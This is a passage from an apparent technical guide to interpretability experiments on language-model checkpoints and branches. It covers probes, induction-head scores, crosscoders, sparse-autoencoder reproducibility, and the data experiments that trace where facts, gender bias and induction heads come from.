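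The relevant measure is how far a probe's accuracy in a branch exceeds its accuracy on the untrained model (step 0). Ge and colleagues found features for specific tokens in Pythia even at step 0, so a probe for such a token would succeed before the model had learned anything.

Refitted probes should use the same texts, labels and settings in each branch, and averaging several fits helps because fitting adds some chance variation. Using both fixed and refitted probes is better still. If the fixed probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the feature's direction has probably changed. If both fail, a linear probe can no longer detect the feature at that layer, though it may still be detectable at another.

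### Scores based on function

Researchers can recognise some features by what they do, without finding their direction. An induction head, for example, is an attention head that helps a model continue repeated text. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", the head attends to the earlier "B", which helps the model predict another "B".

To score a head, the experimenter feeds the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. The tokens are random so that the model can't continue the sequence from memory of its training data. At each token in the second copy, the experimenter measures how much of the head's attention goes to the token that came after it in the first copy. The score is the average of these measurements, and a perfect induction head scores 1.

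This score means the same thing in every branch, however the activations have rotated. The usual mistake is to track one particular head, since the mechanism may be in the third head of layer 5 in one branch and the eighth head of layer 6 in another. It is safer to compare the highest score in each branch, or the number of heads above a threshold. A low score rules out only this mechanism. The model may copy text in some other way, so the experimenter should also measure how well it predicts the repeated tokens. Some of the data experiments described later use similar scores.

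Functional definitions can also identify features found by other methods. Ge and colleagues applied simple rules, such as whether a feature consistently activates after the same token, to 32,768 learned features from the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model. They found 230 previous-token features, which mostly formed between training steps 1,000 and 5,000, and 827 induction features, most of which formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Most features have no known function to score, so experimenters need a more general method for those.

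### How a crosscoder compares checkpoints

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features without labels. Its encoder turns the model's activations into thousands of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations by adding up the directions of the active features. A crosscoder does this for several checkpoints at once and can do the same for several branches.

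Let $a^c(x)$ be the activations of checkpoint $c$ at token $x$. The encoder combines the activations of all the checkpoints into one set of feature activations $f_i(x)$. The decoder then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations separately:

$$\hat a^c(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^c + b^c$$

Here $d_i^c$ is the direction of feature $i$ in checkpoint $c$, and $b^c$ is a constant. In the version used by *Crosscoding Through Time*, training minimises

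$$\sum_c \lVert a^c(x) - \hat a^c(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i^c \rVert$$

The first part measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A feature can have a different direction in each checkpoint, but it has only one activation at each token. The crosscoder therefore treats two directions as the same feature if they activate on the same texts, even if they are at right angles. If a feature is missing from one checkpoint, a long $d_i^c$ would worsen the reconstruction there and add to the penalty, so training shrinks it. To compare a control and a treated branch, the experimenter can use the relative decoder norm:

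$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{treated}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{control}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{treated}} \rVert}$$

A value near 0 means the feature is specific to the control branch, a value near 1 means it is specific to the treated branch, and a value near 0.5 means both branches share it.

Ge and colleagues checked these lengths against probes refitted at every checkpoint. The longer a feature's decoder vector was, the lower the probe's loss, with an average correlation of −0.867. The probes used labels from the crosscoder itself, so the check shows that the lengths track how readable the crosscoder's features are, but not whether it missed any features.

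The penalty can also make a weak feature look absent. If a feature has true strength $s$ in one branch and its activation is held at 1, the decoder length $n$ that minimises $(s-n)^2 + \lambda n$ is $s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6 and the feature has strength 1.0 in the control branch and 0.4 in the treated branch. The learned lengths are 0.7 and 0.1, so $r_i$ is 0.13, while the true strengths would give 0.29. A feature that the treatment only weakened therefore looks almost specific to the control. Refitting a probe in both branches for each supposedly specific feature can catch this error.

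Another error is splitting one shared feature into two. Ge and colleagues saw this occasionally among very active features, whose activation patterns differed slightly between checkpoints. In a branching experiment, a split could make it look as if the treatment had removed one feature and created another.

### Two studies of pretraining

Ge and colleagues found two main groups of features. Some existed at random initialization, dropped and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, and the majority of these lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Features that a language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100.

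*Crosscoding Through Time* compared two or three checkpoints at a time in 1-billion-weight models. In Pythia, the features that mattered for subject–verb agreement after 1 billion tokens often detected particular pieces of words, such as the ending "-ans". After 4 billion tokens, broader features had appeared, including one for plural nouns that describe people. A feature for prepositions became important later, by the end of training, when accuracy had long since levelled off. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, many features specific to one language gave way to features shared between languages, though this happened less for Hindi and Arabic.

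Both studies tested whether the features affected the model's output. Ge and colleagues used gradients to estimate each feature's contribution to three tasks, then removed the highest-ranked features or kept only those. Removing a few tens of features disrupted a task, and keeping only a few tens recovered it. This shows that the features were necessary and sufficient for a trained model's output, but not whether a particular kind of data was necessary for them to form.

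*Crosscoding Through Time* measured how strongly the model favoured the wrong verb form over the correct one, with $m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{correct})$. A feature's indirect effect is the increase in $m$ when the feature is set to zero. The researchers estimated this effect from gradients and compared its size between checkpoints, much as the relative decoder norm compares the lengths of decoder vectors. They then removed the ten most important features for each task, one at a time, to see which checkpoint each removal affected more.

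*Crosscoding Through Time* found that the gradient estimates predicted these results very well, with average rank correlations of 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo. The correlations for decoder lengths averaged 0.787 and 0.843, but one comparison of early Pythia checkpoints gave only 0.316. So a feature's decoder length can be a poor guide to how much a checkpoint relies on it. The comparison somewhat favours the gradient estimates, because the researchers also used them to choose which features to remove.

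A crosscoder also leaves out part of what a model has learned. When the researchers replaced Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 at the end of training. A feature missing from the dictionary may therefore still be in the model.

Neither study compared branches, so neither shows what caused the features to form.

### Dictionaries trained with different seeds

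Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each branch and then matching their features would produce many false differences, because the dictionary each autoencoder learns depends heavily on chance.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries on the same layer of the same Pythia model. Both had about 32,000 features and used the same data in the same order, and only their initial weights differed. The researchers paired the features one to one to maximise their average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

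Only 42% of the features were shared. By this measure, two identical branches would appear to differ in 58% of their features. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, so the unmatched features were not all noise.

The overlap was higher when dictionaries were smaller or trained for longer. It was also higher for dictionaries trained with a penalty on active features than for TopK dictionaries, which allow a fixed number of features to be active at once.

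Good reconstruction does not guarantee that a dictionary has found reproducible features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run. But in one type of dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, only 2% of features closely matched the largest run at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. They also prove that more data eventually gives matching features if there is a single best dictionary, ignoring the order of its features, and training finds it. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that training often doesn't find such a dictionary.

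The dictionaries may still have more in common than the matching suggests. Ghosh and colleagues cite later work in which the features that changed with the seed clustered in small groups of dimensions that were reproducible. Two dictionaries might describe the same plane with different pairs of axes, as one map might use north and east and another northeast and southeast, so no single axis would match. An experimenter can therefore look for agreement between groups of features before concluding that a feature has disappeared.

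It is better to train one crosscoder on all the branches, or to train a dictionary on the parent and fine-tune a copy on each branch. The copies start with the same features in the same order, so far fewer features will differ by chance. A result should still hold when the whole procedure is repeated with a new dictionary seed.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can change a model's activations even on unrelated texts. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. The models' training data included examples of risky financial advice and documents with false facts about baking cakes. Researchers often use such models as "model organisms", stand-ins for models that have picked up a trait in ordinary training.

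For each model, the researchers ran 10,000 unrelated texts through the versions before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote made its answers resemble the fine-tuning data. The researchers also gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to identify what the model had been trained on. With up to five questions to the models, the agent identified the general topic for 91% of them. An agent without the activation differences identified it for only 39%, even with fifty questions.

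These traces appear to come from the fine-tuning data being narrow. Ordinary chat training left few or none. Mixing in one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agents generally failed to find the topic. However, some models, especially a small Llama model, also learned the false facts less well with mixed data.

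A method that finds a planted trait in a narrowly fine-tuned model may miss the same trait in a model trained on varied data. The narrow model is still a valid treated branch for studying the effects of narrow fine-tuning, but it is a poor substitute for a model that has had ordinary fine-tuning.

The traces can also distort a probe's output. If fine-tuning moves the activations by the same vector $\delta$ on every text, the output of a fixed linear probe with weights $w$ changes by $w \cdot \delta$, whether or not the feature is present. A good placebo is a branch fine-tuned on equally narrow data about an unrelated topic. If the probe's output changes as much in the placebo branch as in the treated one, the treatment's content probably did not cause the change.

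### Calibrating the instrument

Before testing a treatment, the experimenter needs to know how often the chosen instrument reports a difference that isn't there, and how often it misses one that is. The calibration has five steps:

1. Fix the instrument, the test texts and the threshold for calling a feature different.
2. Apply the instrument to two control branches with different seeds. The share of features it calls different is the false-positive rate.
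3. Train a branch with a planted difference, such as a fictional fact, and confirm from its answers that it has learned it.
4. Apply the instrument to this branch and a control. The share of planted differences it finds is its sensitivity.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with weaker differences, mixed into varied data, until the instrument starts to miss them.

Suppose a crosscoder with 16,384 features calls 2% of them different between two control branches, and 2.5% different between a treated branch and a control. The second comparison gives about 410 features, which sounds like a large effect, but chance alone would give about 328. If the false-positive rate is $p$, the sensitivity is $s$ and the instrument calls a share $q$ of the $N$ features different, the estimated number that really changed is

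$$R = \frac{N(q-p)}{s-p}$$

With a sensitivity of 70%, $R$ is about 120. The instrument would detect about 84 of these changed features, so only about a fifth of the 410 on its list would reflect a real change. The estimate also depends heavily on the false-positive rate. A second pair of control branches might give a rate of 2.5%, which would make $R$ zero. Measuring how much the rate varies requires several control pairs, with a new crosscoder fitted to each, because the fitting contributes to the instrument's noise. If the treatment makes branches drift further apart, placebo branches give a fairer rate than controls.

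An extra test requires no further training of the model. The experimenter saves the activations of one control branch and multiplies them all by a random rotation matrix. The rotated copy contains exactly the same information, so a good instrument should show no loss. A fixed probe will fail this test, but a refitted probe should pass, as should a crosscoder trained on both copies.

### Readable features and used features

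A calibrated instrument can show that a feature is readable from a branch's activations, but not that the model uses it. The deciding test is ablation, in which the experimenter removes the feature while the branch is running and measures whether the behaviour changes more than it does when a comparable direction is removed.

Minder and colleagues used a version of this test that also suits branches. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along a single direction $v$ with those of the original. For a treated and a control branch, the replacement is

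$$\tilde a^{\text{treated}} = P\, a^{\text{control}} + (I-P)\, a^{\text{treated}}, \qquad P = \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

where $P$ picks out the part of the activations along $v$ and $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. When $v$ was the trace of narrow fine-tuning, the replacement raised the loss on the fine-tuning data, so the models were using it. In the Qwen and Llama models, it also lowered the loss on ordinary text, which suggests that the trace was a form of overfitting.

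For comparison, they repeated the replacement along 64 other directions, each the difference between the model's activations at two random tokens. Completely random directions would have been too weak a comparison, because a model may ignore most of them. Replacements along the comparison directions had little effect in Qwen and Llama but more in Gemma, whose activations had changed so much during fine-tuning that replacing almost any direction did some harm. The same problem could affect branches that have drifted far apart. If the feature's direction has changed, each branch also needs its own $v$, and it is simpler to set the feature to its average value within the branch than to copy activations from another branch.

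The distinction matters in the bracket example. Suppose the researchers refit the probe in a control branch and a treated branch, and measure how often each closes brackets correctly.

| | Control (code kept) | Treated (code replaced) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of refitted probe | 88% | 85% |
| Brackets closed correctly | 90% | 62% |
| After removing the feature | 65% | 61% |
| After removing a comparison direction | 89% | 61% |

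Only the control branch makes much use of information about open brackets. Removing the feature lowers its score by 25 points, but lowers the treated branch's score by only 1. The probe alone would suggest that the code made little difference, because both branches contain the information.

An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret. The probe's direction may capture only part of the feature, so the experimenter should fit a new probe after the removal and check that it can't detect the feature. Another feature may also produce the same behaviour once the first is removed, and in that case the behaviour will change only if both are removed. Since ablation is applied to a finished branch, it can't show what the model would have learned if the feature had been blocked during training.

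## Which pretraining data produce a feature or a piece of knowledge?

Ablation shows what a trained model relies on. To find out which texts produced a feature or a piece of knowledge, an experimenter has to change the texts and train the model again, and every way of changing them has side effects.

| Design | What the experimenter does | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes texts and closes the gap | Later texts move into different batches, and the run gets shorter |
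| Masking | Leaves texts in their batches but ignores their gradients | Each update averages over fewer texts |
| Replacement | Swaps texts for others of equal length | The model learns from the new texts |
| Editing | Changes particular words | Some sentences become false or odd |
| Duplication | Repeats texts | The run gets longer, or other texts drop out |
| Injection | Adds texts with invented content | The model trains on unusual text |

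### Replacing the documents behind a fact

Nadkarni and colleagues used replacement to test a common explanation of how models learn facts. Models tend to know a fact better if its subject and object, such as "France" and "Paris", often appear in the same documents. Models may learn the fact from those documents, but famous facts may also be easier to learn in other ways.

The facts came from ParaRel, a collection of statements such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens". There were about 9,250 of them, covering 12 relations. A fact counted as known if the model ranked the right object above the other candidates.

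They selected facts the model had only just learned. For each fact, the model had to be wrong at every earlier checkpoint, correct at the chosen one, and still correct at later ones up to step 10,000 (for the 1-billion-weight model) or step 30,000 (for the 7-billion-weight model). Both models learned most of their facts within the first few thousand steps, so the branch points are early, at steps 1,500 and 2,500 in the smaller model and steps 2,000 and 3,000 in the larger one.

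They then searched the text between the branch point and the chosen checkpoint for documents that mention both the subject and the object of a selected fact. They replaced each one with an unrelated document from the next stretch of data, and over 96% of the replacements had the same number of tokens as the original. The branches kept the parent's optimizer state, learning-rate schedule and data order, and trained for 500 steps in the smaller model or 150 in the larger. In a more drastic edit, they replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object. Each condition, including the original data, had five runs.

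| | Documents with both names replaced | Documents with either name replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Share of documents | 0.5–4.7% | 17.3–43.7% |
| Share of tokens | 1.0–8.5% | 28.2–53.4% |
| Accuracy on the selected facts | Lower, but still 30.7–66.5 points above baseline | No sign of learning left |

The baseline always predicts the most common object for each relation. Documents with both names therefore help the model learn a fact, but it learned many of the facts without them.

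In the reverse experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues tried to teach facts early. They took facts that the parent learned one checkpoint later and moved the documents containing both names into the earlier stretch, replacing 1.3–9.9% of its documents. Accuracy rose well above the baseline but fell short of 100%, although the parent had learned all of these facts by the next checkpoint.

The unselected facts served as controls. Accuracy on them hardly changed, so the edits did not damage the models' factual knowledge in general. But these controls are less sensitive than the selected facts, because they include facts the model had learned some time earlier and facts it had never learned and so could not lose. Facts it had only just learned are probably the first it would lose after any disturbance. A stricter control would be to replace an equal number of random documents and test the same selected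 facts.

In another comparison, which comes closer to this, they replaced each document that contained both names with one that expressed the same kind of relation between a different pair. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with unrelated replacements. Training on documents about other capitals apparently does not make up for missing the ones about France and Paris.

### Teaching a model invented facts

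Many facts survived. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned them from documents it saw before the branch point, or pieced a fact together from several documents that each contain only part of it.

Invented facts avoid this problem because no other training text contains them. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024, a different team from the Chang and colleagues of the jailbreak experiments) used passages that GPT-4 wrote about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars. They resumed OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, restoring the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule. They then inserted each passage into the original data as ten identical copies at intervals of 100 steps, ten paraphrases at the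 same intervals, or a single copy.

After every step, they measured the log-probability $\ell$ that the model gave to a missing phrase in each of 1,800 test sentences. Some sentences came word for word from the passages, some were paraphrases, and others required combining several sentences. If the model trains on a passage at step $t_i$, its gain is

$$E = \max_{t_i < t \le t_i + 50} \ell(W_t) - \ell(W_{t_i})$$

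The window is 50 steps long because Adam's running average spreads the effect of one batch over many updates. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, a gradient keeps only $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%, of its original weight in the average after 50 steps.

The log-probability jumped after each encounter and then fell until the next one. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the model also forgot them faster, so both ended at similar levels after 2,000 steps. Gains were larger in the 7-billion-weight model than in the smaller one, but they were no larger at later checkpoints, even when all the branches used the same constant learning rate. Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiments, which Nadkarni and colleagues cite, suggest that later checkpoints may even learn new facts less well, and link this to a fall in the entropy of the model's activations during pretraining.

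The formula slightly exaggerates the gains because the highest of 50 noisy measurements will usually be above the starting value, even if the passage taught the model nothing. Applying the same formula to a control branch without the passage would show how much to subtract. The correction matters most for the sentences that require combining information, where the gains were smallest.

Small gains that add up can also explain why removing documents sometimes has no visible effect. Suppose a model answers a question correctly once the log-probability of the answer has risen by 3, and five documents have each left a lasting gain of 0.8, for a total of 4. Removing any one document leaves a gain of 3.2, so the model still answers correctly, but removing any two leaves 2.4, and it answers wrongly. Someone who removed one document at a time and looked only at accuracy would conclude that none of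 the five mattered, even though each removal lowered the log-probability by 0.8.

### Redundant causes

A finer measurement doesn't help if either of two sources is enough by itself, as with the encyclopedias and textbooks in the earlier example. Suppose four branches with negligible noise give these accuracies on a set of facts:

| | Textbooks kept | Textbooks replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedias kept | 80% | 76% |
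| Encyclopedias replaced | 78% | 40% |

Replacing only the encyclopedias costs 2 points and replacing only the textbooks costs 4, but replacing both costs 40. If $Y_{et}$ is the accuracy, with $e$ and $t$ equal to 1 when encyclopedias and textbooks are kept and 0 when they are replaced, the interaction is

$$I = Y_{10} + Y_{01} - Y_{11} - Y_{00} = 76 + 78 - 80 - 40 = 34$$

So 34 of the 40 points depend on having at least one of the two sources. Saying that encyclopedias account for 2 points would be misleading, because they add 36 points when the textbooks are removed.

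With five sources, testing every combination takes 32 conditions. A smaller design replaces all five, then restores each one alone, which takes seven conditions including the control. This finds sources that are sufficient by themselves, but it misses pairs that are sufficient only in combination.

The model may also have learned part of a fact from documents it saw before the branch point. Starting the replacement several stretches earlier would show how much those documents contributed, but the branch would be longer and noisier.

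### Facts chosen because the model had just learned them

Selecting facts that the model has just learned means that accuracy on them will tend to fall in a repeat run, even with the original data. This regression to the mean occurs because some of the parent's right answers were luck. If two answers are almost equally likely, rounding differences can make one run give the right answer and an exact repeat give the wrong one.

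Nadkarni and colleagues measured how large this effect can be using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and from OpenBookQA and SciQ, which cover science. Many of the questions have no obvious pair of names to search for, so they used two retrieval methods. BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the question and its answer, while DPR compares learned numerical summaries of the texts. The researchers replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents for each question and trained three runs per condition.

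The parent had answered all the selected questions correctly, so its accuracy on them was 100% by construction. The new runs scored as follows:

| Model and test | Original data | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
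| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

Repeating the same training on the same data lowered accuracy by 10 to 22 points. Using the parent's saved checkpoint as the control would have counted this whole drop as an effect of the documents. In the 1B model on MMLU, for example, the DPR replacement would have appeared to lower accuracy by 14 points. Compared with the repeats, the drop was only 3.8 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +10 based on three runs on each side.

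The same thing happened in reverse when the researchers tried to teach answers early. They selected questions that the parent run got wrong at the earlier checkpoint, but repeat runs on the original data got 12–21% of them right. Adding documents retrieved with BM25 still raised accuracy 7.5 to 47.5 percentage points above the repeat runs.

Exact repeats also differed, with standard deviations between 0.8 and 4.9 points. Part of this variation is due to the small number of questions. The 7B model answered only 50 OpenBookQA questions, so each answer was worth 2 points.

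Selecting questions is still useful because it tests for an effect where one is possible. In the 1B model, replacing BM25 documents lowered accuracy by 13.8 points on 160 MMLU questions, or about 22 questions. Across all 14,042 questions in the test, losing 22 would lower accuracy by 0.16 points, too little to notice. The 13.8-point drop applies only to answers the model had just learned, and it probably overstates how much the same edit would affect well-established knowledge.

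### Side effects of large edits

Replacing every document that mentions "France" removes facts about France, but also texts about cooking, football and the European Union, and it makes the word "France" rare. A model may then give "France" as an answer less often, whatever the question. This might explain part of the drop in accuracy when Nadkarni and colleagues replaced up to 53% of tokens. However, accuracy on the control items stayed stable, which is evidence against this explanation because many of them probably have the same countries as answers. Reporting accuracy separately for control items that share an answer with a selected fact would show whether the explanation is right.

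Even a narrower search picks up many irrelevant documents. The researchers had GPT-5 judge a sample of the documents matched in their experiments with the 1-billion-weight model, covering ParaRel and the three question collections. Depending on the test and search method, 40–92% of the sampled documents were on the same topic as the question, but only 10–61% contained enough information to answer it. GPT-5's judgements agreed only moderately with a human's. BM25 found relevant documents more often than DPR, which fits with its larger effects on accuracy.

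The share of documents replaced is a poor measure of how much an edit changes the data. Nadkarni and colleagues also compared how often each token occurred before and after the edit, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. The divergence was 0.003–0.017 when they replaced documents containing both names, and 0.047–0.096 when they replaced documents containing either name.

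To study gender bias, the researchers used pairs of sentences that mention two professions and differ only in a pronoun. The model was tested on identifying which profession the pronoun referred to. They selected pairs in which the model was right when the pronoun matched the stereotype and wrong when it didn't. In documents that mentioned the profession, they then swapped every stereotypical pronoun for the opposite one and left the rest of the text intact. They used a grammar parser to choose between forms such as "her" and "hers".

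The swap reduced the bias in both models, for male and female stereotypes, over three runs per condition. It changed only 0.4–0.7% of tokens, but the divergence was 0.006–0.021, about as large as in the fact experiments, which replaced up to 8.5% of tokens. Pronouns are so common that swapping them noticeably shifts the overall distribution. The swap also changed pronouns that referred to someone other than the person with that profession. The experiment therefore shows that pronouns in these documents affect the bias, but not that the model learned it from sentences linking a pronoun to a profession. The number of test pairs was also small, from 18 to 91.

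An earlier experiment changed pronouns much more broadly. In *Pythia*, the paper that introduced the Pythia models, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) separately repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of training (about 10,000 and 30,000 steps) with most masculine pronouns made feminine. Both changes lowered bias on the test they targeted. The original model serves as a control because it trained for the same number of steps. Sellam and colleagues had no matching control for the 50,000 steps of training they added on swapped text.

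However, the 21% branch started earlier and contained more edited text, so either could explain a difference between it and the 7% branch. Swapping pronouns for 10,000 steps from the earlier branch point, then returning to the original text, would help separate the two effects.

### More data or new data?

Adding texts to a training set changes both its content and its size. In the parity experiment, Ma controlled for size by giving one branch new strings and another the same number of repeated strings.

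The main measurement was the effective number of independent patterns in the model's answers, which would be 1 for a model that had learned the correct rule perfectly. At the branch point, after training on 64 strings, the 25 models averaged 9.4 and got all 11 outputs right for 8% of inputs. Ma then added between 16 and 1,216 strings.

With 1,216 new strings, the measure fell sharply. After 25 updates it was 5.1 lower than in the branch with repeats, and after 800 updates it was 6.6 lower, with all 25 models differing in the same direction. The branch with repeats ended close to where it had started. With 16, 32 or 64 additions, the measure was higher with new strings than with repeats.

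The branches with repeats also control for regression to the mean. Ma chose models with high starting values, at least 8.75, so those values might have fallen anyway. But the branches with repeats started from the same models, and their values did not fall in the same way.

Training on new strings reorganised the branch's answers before it could solve those strings. After 25 updates, it got only 1.5% of them right, about the same as for strings it had never trained on, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the early change.

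The two branches also differ in how often they repeat each string. With 128 examples in a batch, 800 updates use 102,400 examples. In the largest experiment, the branch with new strings trained on each string about 80 times, while the branch with repeats trained on each of its 64 strings about 1,600 times. The result could come partly from repeating the old strings less often. In a run of fixed length, adding new texts always means training less on the others, so no placebo can remove this difference entirely.

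In an equivalent experiment on a language model, one branch could replace code with new prose, and another could replace it with prose the model had already trained on. Neither branch would include code, so comparing them would show how much new prose matters. Without this comparison, an experimenter might attribute the benefit of new prose to the removal of code.

### Texts that speed up induction heads

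Most features, unlike facts, have no names to search for in the training data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) ranked training texts with influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how much each text affects a chosen part of the model. They then tested the ranking by retraining Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights.

The researchers studied induction heads and previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. The public Pythia checkpoints were too far apart to show these heads forming, so the researchers trained the models from scratch and saved checkpoints more often. In the smallest model, the induction head formed between steps 1,000 and 2,000. They ranked all 1,024,000 texts from that period and selected the top 100,000, just under 10%.

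In the deletion branches, they kept these texts in the batches but masked their gradients. In the duplication branches, they inserted extra copies shortly before or during the head's formation. At 1,024 texts per batch, 100,000 copies add about 98 steps, and the extra steps alone could make a head form sooner. In placebo branches, they masked or added the same number of random texts.

Deleting the selected texts delayed the heads or weakened them over the period, and duplicating the texts made the heads form sooner. The random texts had little effect. The top-ranked texts were often highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX, code, tables and even meaningless repeated strings. This makes sense because induction heads continue repeated text. But simple repetition did not explain the whole effect. In a stricter comparison, Chen and colleagues matched random texts to the selected ones on repeated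 two- and three-token sequences, among other properties, and the selected texts still had a larger effect.

Deleting the selected texts delayed the heads, but they eventually reached similar strengths with or without the texts. The texts were necessary only for the heads to form by a certain step, though Chen and colleagues call them necessary. The bracket feature also formed late, by about 6,000 steps.

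The induction head's score also rose considerably when the researchers randomly masked 95% of the texts used to train the smallest model. If the head develops from a random 5% of texts, no small set of special texts can be essential. The model still received more than a twentieth of the usual training, however. Adam divides each update by the typical size of the gradients, so masking most of a batch makes the updates noisier but not much smaller. The remaining 50 or so texts per batch were apparently enough for the head to develop.

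The texts' content mattered more than their timing. High-influence texts were spread evenly throughout the period, although the head's score rose abruptly. Chen and colleagues also replaced the high-influence texts from steps 1,400–1,500 with similar ones from earlier or later, and these replacements all worked better than random texts. The abrupt rise therefore probably did not depend on an unusual batch appearing at the right time.

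They also had a language model describe the structure of the top 2,000 texts and write programs that generate new texts with the same structure. Adding these texts raised the induction score at the end of the period in all four models, for example from 0.304 to 0.352 in the model with 70 million weights. Since the programs filled the templates with new content, the result suggests that the repeated structure matters more than the meaning.

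### How reliable are the induction-head results?

Baherwani and colleagues found that Pythia models with different seeds learned to copy repeated text at very different steps, so chance variation in timing is a serious concern for Chen and colleagues' branches. Chen and colleagues used the original Pythia seeds in their retraining experiments. Their appendix tests different seeds, but only to see whether the ranking selects the same texts, which it mostly does. That test doesn't show how much the timing of a head would vary if they retrained the same branch with other seeds.

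The placebo branches give some evidence that the effects are not due to chance. A tiny disturbance at the start of training can send two copies of a run to different solutions, and masking random texts disturbs a run just as early as masking selected ones. If such disturbances often moved the heads by hundreds of steps, the random branches should have shown it, but they stayed close to the original run. Chen and colleagues also describe the effects as consistent across the 16 combinations of model size, head type and direction of edit. These 16 results are not independent, since models of the same size share initial weights and most of their data, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern.

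It is less clear whether the results hold for other parents, because the same texts could affect timing more or less with different initial weights. The small differences between some of the artificial datasets are also hard to judge without repeats. In the largest model, texts based on its own ranking gave a score of 0.521 and texts based on the 14-million-weight model's ranking gave 0.558, a difference that could be noise.

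Tracking one head causes another problem in the largest model. When Chen and colleagues edited the data, some heads became weaker while others became stronger, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. In the smallest model, no head's score changed by more than about 0.1, and most moved in the same direction. A lower score for one head in a larger model may therefore mean only that another head is performing induction instead.

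### Do induction heads cause in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's ability to improve its predictions using earlier parts of the same text. It tends to appear at about the same time as induction heads, so researchers suspected that the heads produce it. Chen and colleagues tested this by measuring both in their branches. Duplicating the selected texts strengthened the induction heads and improved in-context learning, while deleting those texts weakened both. They consider this direct causal evidence for the link but acknowledge that there could be hidden common causes.

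The experiment shows that the texts affect both induction heads and in-context learning, but not that one affects the other. Repetitive texts may strengthen induction heads and also teach the model other ways to use earlier text, such as keeping track of the topic or format. If so, in-context learning would improve even if the heads didn't contribute.

Suppose an edit changes the head score by $a$, each unit of head score changes in-context learning by $b$, and the edit also has an effect $c$ that bypasses the heads. The total effect on in-context learning is

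$$\Delta = ab + c$$

The experiment measures $\Delta$ and $a$. If the edit lowers the head score by 0.10 and in-context learning by 0.04, the result is equally consistent with $b = 0.4$ and $c = 0$ or with $b = 0$ and $c = -0.04$. Running more seeds would make the estimates of $\Delta$ and $a$ more precise, but it would not distinguish between the two explanations.

The score for in-context learning is also ambiguous, because it can improve when only the early predictions get worse. Chen and colleagues took the loss at token 500 and subtracted the average loss over the first 50 tokens. A more negative score is meant to indicate that the model makes better use of context. But if an edit raises the early loss from 6.0 to 6.2 and leaves the later loss at 5.0, the score still changes from −1.0 to −1.2. Reporting the two losses separately would show which one changed.

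Removing the induction heads from the finished branches is a more direct test. Suppose context lowers the loss by 0.50 in the control branch and by 0.46 in the deletion branch. If removing the heads reduces both figures to 0.20, the 0.04 difference between the branches depended on the heads. If it reduces them to 0.20 and 0.16, the difference came from something else. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Crosbie and Shutova (2025) in which removing induction heads from finished models impaired the models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt. This supports $b$ being above zero in finished models, but it doesn't show how much of the data's effect passed through the heads.

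A stricter experiment would block the attention pattern of induction heads throughout training in two branches, so that the heads can't form, and mask the selected texts in only one of them. If in-context learning were still worse in the branch with masked texts, the texts would also have to affect it through a mechanism other than induction heads.

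## Which fine-tuning data produce a trait?

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so an experimenter can usually run several branches for each suspected cause. The experimenter usually starts from one released model, builds several fine-tuning sets of the same size and form that differ in one property, trains a copy of the model on each, and evaluates every copy the same way.

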